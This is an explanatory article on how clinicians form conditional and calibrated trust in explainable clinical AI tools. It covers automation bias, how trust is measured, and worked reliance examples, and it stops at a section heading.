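# Conditional trust in explainable clinical AI: how clinicians decide when to rely on AI advice

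## What calibrated and conditional trust mean in clinical AI

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. Some of it is simple, such as an alert that two drugs interact. Much of the newer software uses machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past patients' data. Clinicians cannot follow these models' calculations step by step, so developers often attach a reason to the output. The methods for producing these reasons are called explainable AI. Researchers who study trust in these tools examine when clinicians follow the advice, whether they perform better or worse as a result, and how much the reasons help.

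A sonographer, for example, must judge a fetus's age by eye from an ultrasound image. The sonographer estimates 27 weeks. The software gives 30 and shows parts of earlier scans, from fetuses at about 30 weeks, that the model scored as similar to the current image. The sonographer can accept 30, stay at 27 or choose a figure in between.

The figures in that scene are invented, but Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, put nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the same position. Working alone, the ten clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average, and the model by 9.4. When they could see the model's estimate but not yet its reasons, they were off by 15.7 days. The advice helped a good deal, but they would have done better still, on average, by copying it every time. They also had some reason to defer, since their training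 doesn't cover estimating age by eye.

### The kinds of reason a tool can give

Explainable AI covers any method that shows, with a prediction, some account of how the model reached it. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, take up one that depends on the audience: the reasons have to make the model's working clear to the person who needs them, in this case a clinician. The main families are these:

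- Feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a laboratory value, moved the prediction; drawn over an image, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map.
- A prototype explanation shows stored examples that the model treats as similar to the present case, as with the fetal scans.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the case for the prediction to change.
- Written reasoning is a prose account, produced by a language model, of the findings and steps behind an answer.
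- A confidence figure gives the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, which is closer to a warning than to a reason, though tools often show the two together.

In the United States, showing the reasons for a recommendation can affect whether software is regulated as a medical device. Federal law exempts certain decision support software that meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One criterion is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images remains a device whatever reasons it shows. The FDA also considers the review criterion unmet for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

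An explanation can also sound plausible but misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the output. The similar scans beside the sonographer's estimate might look convincing even if the model had responded to the scanner's settings. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) warn in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence, and they object to evaluations that treat a user's satisfaction with an explanation as a sign of warranted trust.

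### Trust and reliance

A tool's reliability is how often its output is correct, overall or for a stated kind of case. Trust is the clinician's attitude that the tool will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This applies the usual definition, which covers any agent, human or machine, and comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on industrial and transport automation. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far the tool's output changes the clinician's decision.

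Earlier writers had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. Lee and See put these in a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A sonographer with a full waiting room may accept an AI estimate of 30 weeks' gestation without much believing it. For this reason, Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust in Clinical AI* that nobody can infer trust from a single behaviour.

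Lee and See were responding to failures caused by both too much trust in automation and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Human-factors researchers call these two kinds of failure misuse and disuse. The corresponding terms in research on AI advice are over-reliance, following advice that is worse than one's own judgement, and under-reliance, rejecting advice that is better. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse.

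Definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance differ slightly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, regardless of what the person would have decided alone. Nicolson and colleagues compare the advice with the person's own decision. The two approaches give the same result for a yes-or-no diagnosis when clinician and tool disagree, because one of them must be right. They can give different results for an estimate. Suppose a fetus is 29 weeks old, and the sonographer estimates 27 weeks and the tool 30. Both are wrong, but the tool is closer, so a sonographer who stays at 27 has under-relied by Nicolson and colleagues' definition. Their definition seems better suited to clinical work, where an estimated date, dose or risk is seldom exactly right.

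Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The FDA's guidance distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias.

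The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Experience reduced the effect without removing it. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers went from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and a tool that is wrong in twelve of forty cases after a perfect start is unusual, so the percentages should not be applied to a working clinic.

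### Three tests of whether trust fits the tool

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They plot trust against capability, so the two are equal on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. Knowing how much someone trusts a system is therefore not enough to judge whether that trust is appropriate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes many studies for asking users for one overall rating of trust, when calibration concerns whether trust follows capability under the conditions users actually meet.

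A person's trust may roughly match AI models' capability on average and still vary too little between better and worse models. Lee and See use the term resolution for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose one fetal-age model is typically off by five days and another by twenty-five. A sonographer who gives almost the same weight to both has poor resolution, even if that weight suits one of them.

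The remaining test is specificity, which concerns what exactly the clinician trusts. With high functional specificity, a clinician trusts a system's functions to different degrees, perhaps its estimate of fetal age more than its estimate of weight. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the system's capability, for instance when the image is blurred or the patient is unlike those the model was trained on. Many of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment lacked temporal specificity, because their trust suited the first ten suggestions but did not drop when the errors began.

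Lee and See also sort people's grounds for trusting automation into three kinds. Performance is what the system has done and how dependably. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for and whether the current use fits that purpose. Kelly and colleagues similarly distinguish intrinsic trust, which rests on the model's reasoning matching what a clinician would expect, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evaluations and past results.

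An explanation describes how an AI tool reached its output, whereas validation studies measure the tool's performance. People infer one from the other, and much of the disagreement about explainable AI concerns that inference. Clinicians who see a sensible reason tend to conclude that the output is correct. This is safe only to the extent that the tool's outputs are correct when its reasons look sensible, which someone has to measure.

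### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose an AI tool and a clinician each diagnose the same 100 patients. The tool is right in 80 cases and the clinician, working alone, in 70. Their answers overlap as follows.

| Patients | AI tool | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right |
| 20 | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

A clinician who always follows the tool diagnoses 80 patients correctly, and one who never follows it diagnoses 70 correctly. One who picks the correct answer whenever either their own diagnosis or the tool's is right gets 90. That is the most that choosing between the two answers can achieve, because both are wrong for the last ten patients. Compared with always following the tool, calibrated trust could therefore add up to ten correct diagnoses, all for patients whom only the clinician diagnosed correctly.

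The same numbers show how well a clinician must tell good advice from bad to beat the tool. Let *h* be the share of the 20 patients for whom the clinician accepts the tool's correct answer, and *f* the share of the 10 for whom the clinician accepts its wrong one. The clinician then makes 70 + 20*h* − 10*f* correct diagnoses. A clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad accepts both at the same rate, so *h* equals *f* and the total is 70 + 10*h*, which never exceeds 80. The clinician beats the tool only if *h* is greater than 0.5 + *f*/2. For instance, a clinician who accepts wrong advice one time in five must accept correct advice more than three times in five.

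People seem to fall well short of this. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others came from tasks such as spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. Only the AI was right in 21% of cases and only the person in 13%, which is close to the split in the table. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Applied to the 100 patients, those rates give 70 + 6.8 − 2, or about 75 correct, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than copying the tool.

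Berger and colleagues trace the shortfall to two separate weaknesses. People were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they were reluctant to take contrary advice of any quality. In the example, a clinician accepting advice at the measured rates would take about nine of the tool's 30 contrary answers. Accepting nine at random would yield about 73 correct diagnoses, so the discernment people showed adds about two correct diagnoses out of a possible 17. Most participants were not clinicians, so the rates may differ on a ward.

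The clinical evidence on discernment is similar, though. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Trust looked about right when groups were compared. Experts generally have less to gain from AI advice, and in four of the five studies that compared attitudes, they trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Trust in individual recommendations looked worse, because clinicians often could not reliably tell which advice to accept and which to reject. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for trust where the tool warrants it, rather than try to raise trust in general.

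These calculations assume that somebody knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration beyond the well-defined tasks it came from. Calibration needs a known correct output and a stable benchmark, and many real decisions have neither. A fetus has one true age, but nobody may ever learn which of two antidepressants is better for a given patient, and what counts as better may change as the patient and doctor discuss it. This objection is fair for treatment decisions but applies less to existing research, since 36 of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues concern diagnosis.

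### Calibrated models and calibrated clinicians

In machine learning, calibration usually means probability calibration, which is a property of the model. If a model is calibrated in this sense, 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Trust calibration is how well a clinician's trust matches the tool's reliability. Either can exist without the other. A clinician may ignore the confidence figures of a well-calibrated model, or may have learned from experience to discount a model whose confidence figures are regularly too high.

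Probability calibration does not guarantee useful information either. If the tool in the example reported 80% confidence for each of the 100 patients, its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, because it is right for 80 of them, but they would not help the clinician find the 20 errors. To help with individual decisions, the tool's confidence has to be lower for the patients it gets wrong.

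The clinician's confidence in the final diagnosis is another separate quantity, and it can rise without good reason. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed cases with and without a support tool. They were correct 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their average confidence was higher with the tool (1.33) than without it (1.09), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Confidence did not vary with whether the tool was right.

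### Conditional trust

In interviews, clinicians mostly describe their trust in AI as conditional. "I only trust AI 50%," said a nurse in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, who described working through the reasoning independently each time. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* neither rejected AI nor accepted it uncritically; a senior cardiologist first wanted proof that a tool worked in the hospital's own patients. Kelly and colleagues interviewed Danish psychologists, who first made sense of the model's output, then weighed the risk, and then made a "conditional decision to rely", limited to low-risk uses such as screening before an interview.

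Conditional trust is willingness to use a tool only if certain conditions hold, such as local validation or a reason the clinician can check. A clinician can adopt this stance before the tool has assessed any patients. Calibrated trust is trust that matches the tool's record, so judging it requires evidence of how the tool has performed as well as what the clinician says. The two are easy to confuse because a clinician who sets conditions sounds careful.

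Careful clinicians can be badly calibrated. Suppose two clinicians use the tool from the example, and each overrules it for ten of the 30 patients on whom they and the tool differ. The first overrules it for the ten patients it has diagnosed wrongly and ends with 90 correct diagnoses. The second overrules it for ten patients it has diagnosed correctly, accepts its advice on the other 20, and ends with 70, the same as working without the tool. The two might report the same trust on a questionnaire, and a hospital that measured caution by counting overrides would rate them equally. A clinician who overruled the tool for ten of the 30 at random would get about 77. The nurse's 50% carries the same risk if it works as a flat discount on everything the tool produces.

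People who are inclined to trust automation can also be good at checking it. Lee and See report an automation-monitoring experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, but leave this idea for others to test.

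The value of a condition depends on whether it separates the tool's correct answers from its errors, and some conditions that sound reasonable may not. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians judged a tool by continually comparing it with their own clinical judgement, and expected it to earn trust by agreeing with clinical reasoning. This is a sensible way to get to know a tool over some months, but it defeats the purpose as a rule for single patients. A clinician who accepts the tool's answer only when it matches their own will never change a diagnosis, and so will still get 70 right out of 100.

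Local validation, in which a hospital tests the tool on its own patients, shows whether the figure of 80 in 100 holds there. This helps the hospital decide whether to use the tool at all, but it doesn't identify the ten patients for whom the clinician should overrule the tool. The clinician needs a signal that varies from one patient to the next to do that, and the reason shown with the prediction may be one such signal.

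## The conditions clinicians set before they trust an AI tool

When asked what would make them trust an AI tool, clinicians repeatedly name the same conditions. They want the tool to give reasons they can check, agree with clinical reasoning and be tested on their own patients. They also want their hospital's backing, a chance to try the tool before they depend on it, and the ability to override it. Most of these findings come from small studies in which clinicians looked at a prototype or imagined a future tool, so they show what clinicians expect to need, which may differ from what changes their decisions.

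### A reason they can check

In early 2025, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 clinicians in the intensive care units and emergency departments of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and interviewed 11. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The researchers take the 32-point gap as a sign that trust depends more on transparency than on assumed reliability. The gap doesn't quite support that, because the two percentages come from different questions. A clinician can believe that understanding a tool would increase their trust without having a view on whether AI is reliable, and only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice.

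The interviews help explain why clinicians want reasons for AI advice. An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify" and would not trust an output that made no logical sense. The interviewers also showed mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Seven of the 11 interviewees preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind it. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI at all, which seems to conflict with the demand for transparency. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so these preferences cannot be attributed to any single feature.

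The 16 HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted an AI tool to explain its predictions partly so that they could act on the reasons. They used a prototype to review three patients' risk of viral failure (when treatment no longer suppresses the virus). One said that if homelessness accounted for 15% of a patient's risk, a social worker could look for housing. Another had no interest in the weight of each factor. Scores for each factor can't fully meet the first clinician's request, because they show how much homelessness changed the prediction, not how much housing would lower the risk.

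The same clinicians rated the statement "This system is trustworthy" 3.88 out of 5 on average. The prototype was static, and the researchers told participants that its risk levels were illustrations, not the model's predictions for those patients. The rating therefore cannot reflect how well the tool performed. It presumably reflects the design, the choice of variables and what the clinicians already thought of AI.

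Clinicians and AI experts can also mean different things by "transparency". Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. A developer could publish all of those technical details and metrics without helping clinicians decide what to do for a particular patient.

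### Agreement with clinical reasoning

Clinicians often check whether an AI tool's reason is the one they would have given. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, about a model that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. Each saw one prediction for one patient, with three explanations: a chart of feature scores, a table of counterfactuals and a short if-then rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked the feature scores first. Ten said the scores fitted their own clinical view, including a cardiologist who had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most.

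The interviewers also asked what each explanation conveyed about the accuracy of the prediction. Nine participants responded positively about the feature scores and only four about the if-then rule. But all three explanations were for the same prediction from the same model, so the accuracy was the same. Participants seem to have judged the prediction more accurate when the explanation was familiar and easy to follow. The researchers had built the model from 173 observations to produce realistic examples for the interviews, and they state that it isn't adequate for clinical use.

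The five Danish psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed also used explanations to find information they had missed, which looks like a more valuable use. They assessed four invented patients with a model that chooses between treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. One patient had low scores on every questionnaire, and the psychologists found the case hard. The explanation showed that the model had relied mainly on the patient's answer to a background question, which reported a phobia. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer. They could confirm it in the record, which is a stronger check than asking whether the model reasons as they do.

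The psychologists were less comfortable when an explanation cited a demographic factor without showing why it mattered. This caution is understandable, though a factor can predict an outcome well without causing it. A clinician who rejects every unfamiliar reason will reject some advice based on patterns that clinicians have missed.

### Evidence from their own hospital

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 professionals at eight institutions, held between November 2025 and February 2026. A senior cardiologist wanted proof "in our patients and in our hospital," and several other participants gave specific reasons to doubt that results from elsewhere would carry over. An infectious disease specialist said that antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, so a model trained on American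 prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist said that patients often take herbal treatments without mentioning them, and a tool can't warn about an interaction with something that isn't in the record.

These are good reasons for local validation, and other professionals also prioritize it. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, but still consistently asked for explanations. This ranking seems sensible because only validation measures how often a tool is right.

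Many clinicians expect someone else to validate AI tools. A senior oncology nurse in Jordan would trust a tool that the hospital had verified, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Mingels and Penders found that Dutch clinicians largely delegated trust and accountability to institutions but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. Delegation is reasonable, since nurses don't personally test infusion pumps either. But the nurse's trust is only as well founded as the hospital's testing, and the nurse can't tell from an endorsement whether the hospital ran a careful study or accepted the vendor's figures.

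Some clinicians want to try a tool themselves before they trust it. One of the HIV clinicians was "inherently distrustful of AI" but would be open to a tool after using it in parallel with normal practice. During such a trial, the clinician decides as usual and then compares that decision with the tool's output, so the tool's mistakes do no harm.

A personal trial has two limits. First, a tool that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 35 and 45 of 50 patients right, so a clinician could easily think it much better or worse than it is by chance. Second, unless the clinician later learns the correct answer for each patient, the trial measures only how often the tool agrees with the clinician.

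### The right to override, and limits on use

A nurse practitioner in the acute-care study said, "You should be able to override the tool's recommendation." But clinicians who do so may have to justify it. The Jordanian cardiologist said that if a cardiologist rejects the AI's advice and the patient does badly, someone will ask why, yet a cardiologist who follows wrong advice is still responsible. A psychiatrist in the same study as the cardiologist could find nothing in Jordanian law on who is liable for a harmful recommendation.

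Junior staff may find it hardest to override AI. In the Jordanian interviews, 17 of the 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain, and a surgeon doubted that a junior doctor would feel able to question it. An emergency physician in the second year of practice compared AI to "a silent supervisor" and found the idea reassuring. Clinicians who have the right to override AI also may not use it when they should. The trade site DHInsights describes a study published in July 2026 in which doctors were inclined to trust the AI over their own analysis even when the results contradicted the AI.

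Clinicians also limit the tasks for which they would use a tool. In the acute-care survey, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. But the five doctors and advanced practitioners who discussed a sepsis case were sceptical about AI for routine steps such as giving the first fluids, where they already had a protocol, and more receptive for complicated ones such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but severity may make clinicians less willing to use AI and difficulty more willing, because they hesitate when an error could kill and see less point in advice when they already know what to do.

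Other limits leave a clinician to examine the patient after the tool gives its output. One Danish psychologist would let the model send patients on to an interview but never turn them away. A Jordanian participant was comfortable with AI flagging an abnormal heart tracing but not with AI choosing a drug. Such limits reduce the harm an error can do, but they don't make errors rarer or easier to spot.

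### How the stated conditions fare in experiments

People don't always know what influences them, so researchers also vary the features of a tool and observe how judgements change. The SPOT vignette study did this with 275 Spanish health professionals and 16 scenarios, which were short written cases in which the researchers changed particular details, or cues. Process cues, which concern how a tool works rather than how often it is right, made up 80.3% of the total effect size. Stated accuracy had a small effect.

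The size of a cue's effect depends on how far the researchers vary it, so an effect about four times as large does not necessarily mean that professionals care four times as much about process as about everything else together. In an invented example where trust on a rating scale rises by one point for every ten percentage points of accuracy, and the process cues together add two points, process would have the larger effect only if the researchers varied accuracy by less than twenty percentage points.

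| Accuracy figures in the scenarios | Effect of accuracy | Effect of process cues | Process share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or 90% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 60% or 95% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 36% |

The imaginary participants value accuracy equally in both rows, so a narrow range of accuracy figures could produce a result like the Spanish one by itself. The number of cues also matters, because if four of five cues concerned process and all five had equal effects, process would again account for 80%. The 80.3% applies to the cues and levels in the SPOT scenarios and should not be treated as a general measure of what clinicians value.

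The wording of a cue may also matter, because an accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing how well doctors do on the same task. MacKenzie's *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* describes an experiment in which members of the US public considered mock medical visits. They were far more likely to choose visits with AI "performing at or above the level of medical specialists." Performance mattered more to them than a clinician's involvement, which raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%. Patients and professionals may want different things, but the description used in the experiment also compared the AI with specialists, which a percentage alone does not do.

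Evidence on whether explanations increase clinicians' trust is mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation.

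This count deserves little weight. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in every study. All five positive results rest on clinicians' own reports, and one of those studies did not clearly state how many clinicians took part. One of the three studies that found no effect involved two physicians and mainly developed a way of measuring trust.

Two of the ten studies are more informative than the total because they also examined whether explanations improved clinicians' decisions. Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays and diagnostic advice, with and without annotations explaining the advice. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, but physicians without specialist training in radiology diagnosed more accurately with them. Naiseh and colleagues found nearly the reverse among 41 physicians and pharmacists who considered chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations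 made participants more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. Measuring only trust would have made the second set of explanations look more successful.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) raises the same concern about confidence. In the study, 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics used a tool that let them check which features drove a prediction and whether these fitted known disease mechanisms. They rated their trust at 5.18 out of 7. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The researchers write that the tool allows clinicians to "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy," which they appear to regard as an advantage, but this could equally describe poor calibration. With so few clinicians, the study could have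 missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### What clinicians already think of AI

According to a 2025 scoping review, the factors with the most consistent effects were clinicians' prior attitude to AI and whether the AI was correct. The effect of correctness is encouraging, and it need not conflict with the small effect of stated accuracy in the SPOT study. Stated accuracy describes a tool in general, but a clinician who knows the patient can sometimes recognise when a particular recommendation is good. The effect of correctness may still be modest. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people were only somewhat more likely to accept contrary advice when it was correct.

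Prior attitude is more troubling, because clinicians form it before they see the tool work. The Danish psychologists were cautiously optimistic about the model from the start, and four of the five were already experimenting with generative AI in their private lives. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that sceptical clinicians might have judged the same interface more critically. Among the HIV clinicians, prescribers expressed more scepticism, while staff in support and coordination roles reported higher trust, in several cases without much justification. If two clinicians see the same output and the same reason for it but trust the tool to different degrees, at least one of them is responding to something other than its reliability.

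The small studies don't show that experience with AI changes clinicians' trust much. In the acute-care survey, clinicians who had used AI at work were no more likely than others to trust it for stable patients, though a sample of 57 could easily be too small to show a difference. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues found that respondents trusted AI less for direct clinical decisions than for administrative tasks, whatever their previous experience or knowledge of AI.

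### Errors that the clinician and the tool share

One of the HIV clinicians said they would open the tool's explanation only if its risk estimate disagreed with their own feeling about the patient. Many busy clinicians probably do the same. This is efficient, but it leaves errors unchecked when the clinician and the tool are wrong in the same way.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the clinician and the tool disagree about 30 and agree about 70. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, both are wrong about ten of the 70, and these ten account for half of the tool's 20 errors. A clinician who opens explanations only after disagreements will read 30, but none for these ten patients. Even if the clinician then settles every disagreement correctly, the ten wrong diagnoses will remain.

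The habit does save time. The tool is wrong in ten of the 30 disagreements (one in three) but in only ten of the 70 agreements (one in seven). A clinician who has time to read only 30 explanations should read the ones for the disagreements.

The less the clinician's and the tool's errors overlap, the safer it is to ignore the cases where they agree. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong for only about six patients, and about 90% of their shared answers would be right. In the example the figure is 86%. If the clinician also made every one of the tool's 20 errors, they would agree on 90 patients and be right for about 78% of them. That is slightly below the tool's overall accuracy, so agreement would be no reason for extra confidence in the tool.

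A model that learns from clinicians' decisions is likely to share their errors. The Danish model learned from the treatments the clinic's own psychologists had chosen. If they tend to miss a certain condition, the model will probably learn to miss it too, and its agreement will reassure them. One psychologist nearly made this point, saying that trust had grown "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but adding that both might be wrong.

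A clinician who opens the explanation may still miss a shared error. In an interview study that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations, and others used them to confirm what they already thought. If a misleading test result has led both the clinician and the model to the same wrong answer, an explanation that highlights this result will look convincing. An explanation is more likely to help when it highlights something the clinician has not considered, such as the overlooked answer about the phobia. A clinician who opened the explanation for a random one in five of the cases where they and the model agreed would look at 14 more patients. On average, two of these cases would involve shared errors, which the clinician would still have to recognise.

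## How trust and reliance are measured

Interviews and surveys record what clinicians think of a tool. To find out whether it improves their decisions, researchers also have to compare those decisions with the tool's advice and with the right answer. Many experiments collect both kinds of data, which often give different impressions of the same tool.

### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with a list of statements, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used four statements in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Nicolson and colleagues asked their ten clinicians whether they trusted the fetal-age algorithm, distrusted it, were wary of it and felt safe relying on it.

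Some of these items are poorly suited to clinical software. Software has no one's interests in mind, so a clinician who rates that statement must be thinking of the developers or treating the program as a person. One item in the fetal-age questionnaire was about whether clinicians could count on the algorithm to be correct all the time. The algorithm was off by 9.4 days on average, so a clinician with calibrated trust should have disagreed, and strong agreement would have indicated overtrust.

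Researchers who add up the answers to a trust questionnaire into a single score assume that distrust is simply low trust. Scharowski and Perrig tested this assumption by having 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate their trust on a widely used questionnaire. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than the single factor that the questionnaire's developers had proposed. A clinician who values a tool's usual performance but fears its occasional errors might score fairly high on both, which a single total would hide.

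TrAAIT is a 20-item questionnaire that measures clinicians' trust in AI and takes about five minutes. Its developers built it with 93 clinicians who used an AI communication app, then tested it on 73 who used speech-to-text software to write notes. Clinicians' trust explained 56% of the variation in how willing they were to adopt the software. That is a strong relationship, but both measures come from the same people's survey answers. Neither tool gives clinicians a diagnosis to accept or reject, so the result can't show that high scorers follow clinical advice more often, or that they follow the right advice.

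*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI models. Most study teams wrote their own questions instead of using a tested questionnaire, and almost none reused questions from earlier work, which makes their trust scores hard to compare.

The reviewers counted about 30 studies that measured trust and only two that measured reliance, partly because they defined reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine and classed changes of decision under "explanation power". Ten of the 15 studies that measured explanation power did so indirectly, mostly by recording changed predictions or agreement with the system. Of the two reliance studies, one asked participants to rate their willingness to give the system decision power and the other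 interviewed them about it, so neither observed behaviour.

Self-reports predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). Participants who made more use of the AI's explanations also tended to report higher reliance, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance. Wary people may check the evidence more, or people may become wary because of what they find in it, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two.

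### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found each measure in eight of the 22 experiments it reviewed. Measuring switches requires a decision before the advice and another after it for each case, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected both.

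Agreement on its own is a poor measure of reliance, because people can agree with advice they have never seen. If the diagnosis in the example of 100 patients is a yes-or-no question, a clinician who never opens the tool still agrees with it on 70 of them. In the fetal-age study, 35% of the clinicians' unaided estimates already fell within the model's range.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the AI's estimate that the person covers:

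weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates a fetus's gestational age at 200 days, sees an AI estimate of 220 and settles on 213. The sonographer has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0 means no change, 0.5 means moving halfway and 1 means adopting the AI's estimate. A negative value means moving away from the advice, and a value above 1 means moving past it.

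Weight of advice becomes unstable when the clinician's first estimate is close to the AI's. If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the AI estimates 202 and the final answer is 206, the weight of advice is 3, which suggests extreme reliance even though the estimate changed by only six days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.65 could come from clinicians who all moved about two-thirds of the way towards the AI's estimate, or from a group in which 65% copied it and the rest ignored it.

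None of these measures shows whether the reliance was justified, because they are calculated without the correct answer. In the example, the weight of advice is 0.65 whatever the fetus's true age. Moving the estimate from 200 to 213 days cuts the error from 18 days to 5 if the true age is 218 days, but raises it from 5 days to 8 if the true age is 205 days.

### Two ratios for justified reliance

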